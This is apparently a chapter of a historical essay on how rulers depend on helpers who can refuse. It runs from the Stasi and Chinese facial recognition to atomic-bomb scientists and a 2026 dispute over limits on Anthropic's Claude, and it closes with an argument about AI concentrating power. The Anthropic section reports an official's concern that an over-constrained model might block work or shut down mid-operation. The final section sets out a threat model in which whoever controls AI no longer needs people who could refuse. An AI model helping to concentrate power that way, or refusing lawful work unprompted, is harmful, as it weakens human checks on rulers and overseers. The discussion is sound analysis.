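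The theory also explains why a dictator's supporters stay loyal. A supporter who helps a challenger take power can't be sure of keeping a place afterwards. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of keeping one is *W*/*S*, where *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *S* is the size of the selectorate. If the new leader needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a million people, the chance is one in a thousand. In a junta whose leader needs 10 officers out of 20, it is one in two, so he has to pay them better to keep them. A ruler is safest with a small coalition and a large selectorate. A dictator can therefore gain from giving everyone the vote and rigging the election, because this makes each supporter easier to replace.

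Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated *W* and *S* for most of the world's countries. They found that countries with larger coalitions had faster growth, more civil liberties and less corruption, while leaders with small coalitions stayed in office longer. One of their examples is Leopold II. Belgium, where he needed the support of an elected parliament, expanded schooling and restricted child labour during his reign, while in the Congo he relied on forced labour. The two countries had the same ruler but differed in many other ways, including how most Europeans regarded their people.

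The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the coalition measure overlaps heavily with ordinary measures of democracy, and that the book's statistical method credited coalition size with effects that might come from democracy in general. When they corrected the method, many of the results disappeared. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, who wrote the book, accepted the criticism of the method but reported that in new tests coalition size still predicted most of the 31 outcomes examined. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson argued in 2015 that the theory is least useful for comparing one dictatorship with another, because outsiders can rarely tell how many supporters a dictator needs. It is probably best to treat the theory as a good account of leaders' incentives, though how strong those incentives are in practice remains uncertain.

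The theory also helps explain why mass armies did not always bring democracy. A ruler needs his conscripts, but a conscript who will be shot for disobeying is not part of the winning coalition, because he cannot safely withdraw his support.

### Soldiers who fired

In January 1905, Russian soldiers in St Petersburg fired on workers marching to give the tsar a petition, and killed at least 130 people. In February 1917, the tsar's government gave similar orders in the same city. On the 26th, by the Russian calendar, men of the Volynsky regiment fired into a crowd and killed about 40 people. That night in their barracks, they agreed not to shoot again. In the morning they killed their commander and went to other barracks to persuade more soldiers to join them, because they would have been executed if the mutiny had stayed small. By the evening tens of thousands had joined. The tsar abdicated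 three days later.

The soldiers who fired on the 26th had probably not changed their opinion of the tsar by the next morning, but they had learned that the men beside them would also refuse to fire. Hume was right that even a despot has to lead his soldiers by their opinion. But a ruler's need for soldiers protects other people only if the soldiers can find out, before they have to act, that others will refuse too.

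Even then, the ruler may find others who will obey, as the Chinese government did in 1989. In May, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused to lead his men against protesters there. The authorities replaced him, and a court later sent him to prison for five years. Residents blocked the first columns of army trucks without much violence. The government then gathered as many as 200,000 soldiers from several parts of the country, many of whom knew little about the protests. On the night of 3 June these troops, including Xu's old army, shot their way into the centre of Beijing and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

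## Radio, informers and cameras under dictatorship

Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, as the tsar's did in February 1917. A dictator is safer if the crowd never gathers, either because people support him or because the police find the organisers early. Persuading people and watching them both used to take a great many helpers. Radio meant that persuasion needed far fewer, because one speaker could address a whole country. Watching people still took many helpers for most of the twentieth century.

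### German radio before and after 1933

German radio began in 1923 and at first carried mostly music and talks. Around 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, added political news that favoured its side. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before an election, and his party took over the broadcasts. An opponent could hide a printing press in a cellar, but Germany had only a few radio transmitters, and the state already controlled them.

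Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this change of control to measure how radio affected voting. They compared places by the strength of the radio signal, which depended on the location and power of the transmitters and not on listeners' choices. Comparing people who owned radios with people who didn't would have been misleading, because owners were richer, more likely to live in cities, and probably would have voted differently anyway.

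Strong signals were still more common near cities, so other differences between places could explain a link between signal strength and votes. The timing is better evidence that radio mattered. For example, in 1928, before the political news began, the Nazis might get 3% of the vote both in a town with good reception and in one with bad reception. In 1930 they might get 16% in the town with good reception and 20% in the other, and in March 1933, 45% and 43%. Some hidden difference between the towns, such as religion, might explain one of these gaps. To explain both, it would have to hold the Nazis back in the first town for years and then start helping them just as the broadcasts changed sides.

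While the Weimar government ran the political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with radio access. In the campaign of early 1933, the effect reversed. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities.

Radio did not bring Hitler to power, though. The Nazis became the largest party in July 1932, with 37% of the vote, before they controlled any radio stations. They reached 44% in March 1933 after police and stormtroopers arrested thousands of Communists, which probably also helped them. The broadcasts also worked best on people who were already inclined to agree. They increased anti-Semitism where it had been strong for generations, but where it had been weak, they turned listeners against the message.

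Informers saved the Nazi regime a lot of police work. The Gestapo, its secret police, had only about 7,000 employees in 1937, in a country of some 67 million. The historian Robert Gellately studied Gestapo files from the Würzburg area on people accused of friendship or sex with Jews, and found that more than half of the cases began with a tip from the public.

### The Stasi's staff and informers

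East Germany's communist rulers could not count on so many volunteers. Their secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees by the end, according to Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. It also had about 189,000 informers in 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi's archives. The country had 16.4 million people, so roughly one in 59 worked for the Stasi or informed for it. Only a small fraction of the informers were abroad.

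Informers reported on their colleagues, neighbours and friends. The Stasi wanted to know about anything from a private remark to an organised protest, and occasionally told an informer to influence a person or group. Its officers recruited and met the informers, opened letters and tapped telephones. From the 1970s they relied more on *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". They might spread rumours about a dissident, ruin his career or make the members of a group suspect one another, until the group fell apart without anyone going to prison.

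This surveillance took a lot of labour. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the main department for churches, culture and the opposition had 461 employees in Berlin in autumn 1989. A little over 200 of them handled its informers, who numbered about 1,500, or about seven each. An officer had to meet every informer in secret and write up what the informer said, and somebody then had to read and file the reports, so doubling the number of informers would have required nearly twice as many officers.

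The Stasi's full-time staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. It grew fastest when relations with the West were improving, because more diplomats, journalists and relatives were coming in from West Germany, and the Stasi wanted to watch them and anyone they met. Its counter-espionage department grew from 256 people to 988.

Hardly anyone knew how large the Stasi had become. Western estimates in the 1980s were around 25,000 staff. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, later said that the Stasi minister Erich Mielke had told him 35,000, though Gieseke finds this hard to believe. In January 1983, with the economy in trouble, Mielke ordered a freeze on staff numbers. He cited the shortage of money, the small number of young people reaching working age, and the risk that such a large staff posed to the Stasi's secrecy. Growth slowed from about 4% a year to under 2%, but did not stop until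 1987. In 1989 the state planners asked how many people the Stasi employed and what they cost, and Mielke had the request turned down.

### Why it failed in 1989

In June 1989 the Stasi reported that East Germany had about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. The Stasi had informers in many of these groups, but most of the people who brought down the government that autumn had never belonged to one.

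In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen ready, but local leaders got no clear order from Berlin and let the march go ahead. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953, but this time Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks.

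The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. On 4 and 5 December, citizens entered Stasi offices across the country because they had heard, correctly, that staff were destroying files. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, they demanded to look into boilers, ash bins, and employees' car boots and briefcases.

The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Stasi raus, es ist aus*, a booklet of documents, notes that the Stasi had made people feel it was everywhere and could do almost anything. This feeling probably helped the government more than most informers' reports did. An East German who assumed that any friend might be an informer kept his opinions to himself, so his friends couldn't learn that they agreed with him. In Leipzig, people could see how many others were willing to march. The Stasi could deal with a few thousand dissidents one at a time, but it had no method for handling a crowd of 70,000, and nobody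 in charge was willing to have the crowd shot.

### What the informers left behind

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether the informers still affected people after German reunification in 1990. Like Lowes and Montero in the Congo, they compared places on either side of a border, here between Stasi districts. The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that already had problems, so they used only the differences in informer numbers that came from the district offices' own habits. Some offices relied on informers much more than others.

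Where the Stasi had used more informers, people later trusted one another and institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more often unemployed and less often self-employed. The lack of trust may explain the economic losses, since it is hard to run a business without relying on people you don't know well. Comparing areas across district borders does not fully isolate the effect of informers, because East German districts also had their own party leaders and economic planners, who may have differed in other ways.

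The Congo's rubber concessions had the opposite effect on trust, possibly because the companies used armed strangers, whereas an informer in East Germany could be your best friend.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Facial recognition software identifies a person on camera by comparing their face with stored photographs. Chinese police began buying it in large quantities in the 2010s. In August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

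In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether local governments bought facial recognition technology because of unrest, and whether it worked. They identified 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial recognition firms. They then tracked each prefecture (a large city with its surroundings) quarter by quarter.

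Unrest led the police to buy more. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 incidents, led to about 0.7 more contracts in the following quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and considerably more just after it, so the police were apparently reacting to events.

It was harder to find out whether the software reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, the four economists used differences in the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can keep people in one city at home while clear skies let people in another come out. The economists used a computer program to select, from 18 kinds of weather measurement, the combinations that best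 predicted unrest. They then checked whether weather that usually brought people out to protest had less effect where the police already owned a lot of facial recognition.

One standard deviation more police facial recognition weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference, presumably because someone still had to watch the pictures. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the result is not explained simply by well-run cities buying modern equipment.

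A year after buying the software, police departments also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is direct evidence that the technology replaced some officers on the street.

The firms also benefited. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50%. About half of these were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues think this is partly because police contracts give firms access to huge collections of images that they can use to improve other products. They conclude that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other, contrary to the common view that dictatorships are bad at innovation.

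The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in its simplest version the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to a half. The news reports may also be unreliable, because the Chinese state controls the press, and police who prevent protests may also be good at keeping them out of the papers. The economists reply that local unrest is seldom censored and that their counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. They also left out contracts with provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the contracts in Xinjiang, where the state watches the Uyghur minority most closely. They don't think facial recognition is the main reason China is stable.

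### Selling the technology abroad

Firms that won police contracts after unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract was with another public body. Only about 1% of the firms with such police contracts exported at all, so the effect is large but depends on a small number of firms.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, another 2023 paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. Neither their purchases from the United States nor their imports of other advanced technology from China showed this pattern. The buyers' political institutions also tended to get worse around the time they imported Chinese surveillance AI. The imports did not necessarily cause this decline,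 since governments may have bought the equipment after deciding to crack down.

Russia has its own facial recognition industry. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin protested alone on the Moscow metro, carrying a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Because he acted alone, no informer could have given him away, but police found pictures of him online and detained him in the metro a few days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights, and concluded that the police had probably used facial recognition to find him.

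Iran has combined cameras with informers. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer to enforce the law requiring women to wear headscarves. Police and approved members of the public can use the app to report the number plate of a car in which a woman has uncovered her hair, and the owner gets a warning by text message.

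Chinese rules that took effect in June 2025 ban facial recognition in places such as hotel rooms and public toilets, and require organisations that hold facial data on more than 100,000 people to register. But the rules allow facial recognition in public places where public security requires it, so they restrict businesses much more than the police. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research centre in Canberra, reported that Chinese police, courts and prisons were adopting AI tools.

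Newer systems can also work with text. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a ChatGPT user with possible links to the Chinese government who had asked for help planning a system to track Uyghurs and other people the police considered high-risk. The system would have compared travel bookings with police records. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had built it.

### How many watchers per million

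Suppose the police in a city of a million people want to know where 1,000 of them go each day. Following one person around the clock takes at least six officers, two in each of three shifts, so the city needs at least 6,000. Now suppose everyone passes ten cameras a day, and face-recognition software wrongly matches one face in 100,000 to somebody on the police's list. The software will report about 10,000 correct sightings and 100 false ones each day. If an officer takes a minute to check each report, about 21 officers can check them all in an eight-hour day. Even with a hundred technicians to maintain the cameras, this takes about one fiftieth as many people as following the 1,000 in person.

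Real dictatorships have not cut their numbers by nearly that much. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimated that China has 60,000 to 100,000 police officers who specialise in political threats. He also estimated that 0.7 to 1.1% of the population act as informers, based on figures published by some local authorities. The table divides the numbers for each country by its whole population.

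| | Full-time staff per million people | Informers per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Gestapo, 1937 | about 100 | unknown; many unpaid denunciations |
| Stasi, 1989 | about 5,500 | about 11,500 |
| China, Pei's estimates | about 40 to 70 | about 7,000 to 11,000 |

The first column makes the Stasi look more wasteful than it was. Its 91,000 employees included spies working abroad, passport officers, a guard regiment and kitchen staff, while the Chinese figure leaves out the separate Ministry of State Security and the ordinary police, who do much of the daily surveillance. The Gestapo could also call on other police forces. Informer numbers are easier to compare, though many of China's informers probably report very little. Even with its cameras, China has recruited nearly as many informers per head as East Germany did, by Pei's numbers.

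This is probably because cameras and informers do different jobs. A camera can replace the officer who follows a suspect down the street, but not the informer who reports what the suspect says at dinner. Software that reads people's messages may take over some of the informer's work too. A dictator would still need people to make the arrests, and they could refuse.

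## The atomic bomb and the scientists who served the state

People can refuse only if they know what they are helping to do. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them had no idea what they were making. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, told each group only what it needed for its own work. Most of the scientists who did know had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

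### The scientists' petitions

By the spring of 1945, the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work, and its scientists had time to think about what would happen next. In June, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck wrote a report for the government. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because other countries knew the basic science and could catch up within a few years, and that the only real protection was an international agreement. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust the United States and start an arms race, so they proposed showing the bomb to foreign observers first, in a desert or on a barren island.

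Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, left it at Stimson's office with a covering note in which he pointed out that the committee had not considered how many lives a quick end to the war might save. The report also came too late, because on 1 June Stimson's advisers had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. They worried that a demonstration might fail, or might work without persuading Japan's leaders to surrender. Four senior scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, looked at the question again and reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

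Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president directly. In 1939 he had helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. His petition of 17 July 1945, which had 70 signatures, asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Oppenheimer would not allow the petition to circulate at Los Alamos, where his own staff were building the bomb. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it reached Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to drop the bombs. Groves held it until 1 August, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. Truman was in Germany and almost certainly never saw the petition.

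The scientists did not agree either. In July, at the army's request, Compton had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way it found most effective, and 37% wanted a demonstration away from Japan. The most popular choice, with 46%, was "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was so vague that someone who wanted to bomb a city could claim the scientists' support.

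The petition would probably have failed even with better arguments. In 1942, when these physicists were least inclined to use their influence, the army could not have built a bomb without them, and a joint refusal would have stopped the work. By July 1945 the army had the bomb and needed only a few aircrews to drop it.

### Who may order a launch

The scientists had more influence after the war, when they could talk to newspapers and Congress. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed severe penalties on researchers who breached secrecy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed a federation, went to Washington and lobbied against it. Congress passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up a commission of five civilians.

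The commission took over the laboratories and factories and became the only lawful owner of the material for bombs. It also had custody of the bombs, which the military could have only if the president ordered it. The Act moved control from the generals to civilians, but it also made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, with the death penalty for the worst offences. As a result, most citizens could not find out what the commission was doing.

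The president's personal control began as a restraint on the army. Commanders had been under orders since 25 July to drop further bombs as soon as each was ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman stopped this and said nobody was to use another without his express permission. In 1948 he refused to hand the bombs over to the military because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. A policy paper that year left the decision to the president.

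Missiles then shortened the time available for a decision. A bomber took hours to reach its target, but by about 1960 a missile could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States in half an hour. President Eisenhower moved most of the weapons into military hands and secretly allowed some commanders to use them if an attack cut off contact with Washington. From 1962 President Kennedy had coded locks fitted to weapons. The president can still order a launch without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the defence secretary. He may consult advisers, but none of them can veto the order.

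No one else has to agree when the president decides to launch nuclear weapons, so by that measure the decision could not be more concentrated. Officers still have to carry out the order, and they are supposed to refuse an illegal one, but their training and procedures leave little room to do so. They check that the order really comes from the president, and they have only minutes to act. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

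### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs on certain conditions. That spring, a group of advisers that included Oppenheimer had worked out the plan's main idea, that an international body should own every uranium mine and every dangerous plant. They thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and an inspector would have to guess what its owners intended. Under international ownership, any government that ran its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever its intentions.

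Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. His plan of 14 June 1946 had these steps:

1. A treaty would set up an Atomic Development Authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium.
2. The Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb. It would license and inspect safer work, and its inspectors could enter any country.
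3. The treaty would fix penalties for such offences as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its inspectors.
4. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect an offender.
5. Once all this was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first.

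| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Each country keeps its own |
| Inspection | By the Authority, in every country | Left for later talks |
| Penalties | Fixed by treaty | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Veto | None over violations | Stays |
| Existing bombs | Destroyed after the controls work | Destroyed within three months |

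Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs and most UN members sided with Washington. Stalin could expect the United States to get a good list of targets and perhaps never disarm. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs, its only advantage over the much larger Soviet army, and then trust a closed country not to build its own in secret. It was reasonable to fear that the Soviets would, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had supplied the American design.

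On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued until 1948 without agreement. Some historians blame Baruch for insisting on the veto clause, but dropping it probably would not have secured a deal. Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government was willing to take the risks the other asked of it.

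### Why the monopoly did not become world rule

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In October 1945, George Orwell predicted that such an expensive weapon would make strong states stronger. But during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. Dahl's test of power compares what someone does with what he would have done otherwise, and by that test the monopoly gave the United States little power over Stalin.

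One reason is that the United States had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that none was ready to use. Assembling one took a team of specialists about two days. In early 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers able to carry them, and these would have needed bases near the Soviet Union and good maps of its cities, both of which were scarce. The B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Britain during the Berlin blockade were a type that could not carry atomic bombs.

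Even a successful attack might not have won the war. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and still won. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe.

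A few people could destroy a city with an atomic bomb, but the United States would have needed an army of occupation to rule the country afterwards, collect taxes and run the police. Its soldiers wanted to go home. In January 1946 thousands of them demonstrated in Manila and other cities because the army was releasing them too slowly. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947.

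Some people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. Groves argued in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged Western governments to force a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly asked why anyone willing to bomb the Russians tomorrow would not do it today.

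Their proposals became more urgent after the Soviet test, but the government still turned them down. In April 1950 a secret review of American strategy rejected preventive war. It judged that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable, and again that bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union give in. Later that year the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended a general who said he was ready to bomb the Soviet atomic plants.

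It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. The shortage of bombs was partly a choice, since Truman could have made production more urgent in 1946. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, but Truman still did not attack, so a lack of weapons can't be the whole explanation. The expected losses from a war in Europe, and the belief that the public would not accept starting one, probably mattered at least as much. Another American president, or a dictator with the same bombs, might have judged differently.

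### Thurston's letter on military money

Governments had learned from the bomb how useful scientists could be, and after the war the American military paid for much ordinary university research. Many scientists remembered this money as generous and undemanding. Military research funding grew greatly in the 1980s under President Reagan, and its share of federal research and development money rose from about 50% in 1980 to 72% in 1985. Some of the money went to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight.

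In *Military Funding in Mathematics*, a 1987 letter to fellow members of the American Mathematical Society, the Princeton mathematician William Thurston suggested that the military was paying for access to mathematicians' minds rather than for their theorems, which anyone could read. He reasoned that someone trained in mathematics can be useful on all sorts of problems, including weapons, once he starts spending time with the people who work on them. Even the whole federal budget for mathematics research was only about one five-thousandth of the military budget, or roughly the cost of one fighter plane.

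The money also weakened opposition. Scientists were well placed to tell the public that a weapons project would not work, but they seldom criticised a programme that paid their students. At a meeting in 1986, the director of a military mathematics programme urged the people it funded to go out and support it. *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding* (Davis, 1987) quotes Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, as saying of professors who criticised the department that it was a free country "and I'm free not to give money".

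Thurston pointed to computer science as a warning of where this could lead. In 1985, the Department of Defense provided the top four departments with an average of $279,000 per faculty member, nine times the $31,000 provided by the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. Thurston wrote that the military "in effect owned" such a department, and that it usually had the sense not to interfere but could do so whenever it liked. If he was right, professors would choose their topics and their words with the next grant in mind, even in years when the military did not interfere.

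These figures are better evidence of scientists' dependence than of their silence. David Parnas, a computer scientist and longtime consultant to the US Navy, resigned from an SDI panel in 1985 and explained publicly why the system's software could never be trusted. Thousands of physicists and engineers signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. Thurston had anecdotes about people who kept quiet but no count of them, and one would be hard to make.

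Some of Thurston's colleagues replied that a grant for pure mathematics takes money away from bombs. Thurston answered that the sums were too small to matter to the military, while a famous professor's name helped it to sell much larger projects to Congress. An official in charge of SDI research had said almost exactly this about researchers at MIT. Other colleagues said they were doing the same work they would have done with civilian money, which may have been true of many individuals. Davis, who opposed military funding, recalls that mathematicians in the 1960s spent whole semesters at an army research centre in Wisconsin without doing an hour of weapons work. Thurston answered that it could not be true of mathematics as a whole, because the military chose which fields to fund for its own reasons. An army official had described the purpose of his mathematics programme as "shock, blast,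 and penetration".

A third group argued that scientists should go along with a stronger military because voters had elected a government that wanted one. Thurston pointed out that mathematicians' own representatives were lobbying Congress and the Pentagon for military grants, and so were helping to make the decision they claimed to be obeying.

The most practical objection was that mathematics was short of money and could not be choosy. A lobbyist for the profession compared the situation to Dunkirk, where soldiers had to take whatever leaky boats turned up. Thurston thought mathematicians could make an honest case to Congress for civilian funds, but he also pointed out that students might have little choice. If a department shared out a military grant, all its students had to live on military money. If it didn't share the grant, students whose professors refused military funding were likely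 to be worse off.

More than 400 mathematicians sponsored motions on military funding, and the American Mathematical Society decided to put five motions to its 20,000 members by post, according to Shulman's *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds*. About 7,000 voted in early 1988, nearly twice as many as usually voted for the society's officers. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that 57% wanted the society to give no support to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). By two to one, members agreed that military funding "may skew and ultimately injure mathematics", and asked the society to work for a larger share of civilian funding.

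The SDI motion bound the society's representatives but left individual members free to take military funding. This probably made the motion easier to pass, but it also limited what the motion could achieve. A mathematician could vote for it and still apply for a military grant, and anyone who refused a grant left more money for other applicants.

### Anthropic and the defence department

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep its military contract while refusing to allow two uses of its AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept.

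Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

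The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass surveillance of citizens incompatible with democracy, and did not think the law was enough to prevent it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers, but he did not reject them in principle.

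The department mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the department could not negotiate each case or risk having Claude unexpectedly block something. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

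On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign enemies, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

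Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the department could choose any supplier, but had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

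Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports on the news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings before.

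Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. In March it was still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, and an official said it would take more than a month just to begin the change (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

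Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their own names, while their employers kept supplying the department. Unlike most of the Chicago scientists, they knew what they were building and objected before the work was finished. But one company's refusal could only delay the department. To rule out the two uses, all the leading AI companies would have had to refuse together, or Congress would have had to ban those uses.

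## Advanced AI: power without many helpers

It took the US defence department only months to start replacing one company's AI model with others. The larger fear is that AI will let a government or a company replace almost anyone who might refuse an order, including soldiers, officials and engineers. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and the heads of large firms have always needed many people to do their work.
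2. Those people could refuse, and if enough of them refused together, the ruler or employer had to give way.
3. AI systems may become able to do nearly all of that work.
4. Whoever controls the AI systems could then carry on when people refused, so refusal would lose its force.

The historical evidence that rulers need helpers is much stronger than the evidence that helpers can refuse. Cortés needed Tlaxcalan warriors, and the Stasi needed informers. But cotton planters needed enslaved workers just as much, and those workers could rarely refuse and survive. If AI replaced human helpers, it would therefore remove the protection that comes from being able to refuse, but many people never had that protection.

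Even enslaved people had some protection, because their owners lost money if they died. Advanced AI might also take that away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even the worst past societies relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Leopold's Congo shows how little protection this reliance could give, but a ruler who needed nobody's labour would lose nothing if people starved.

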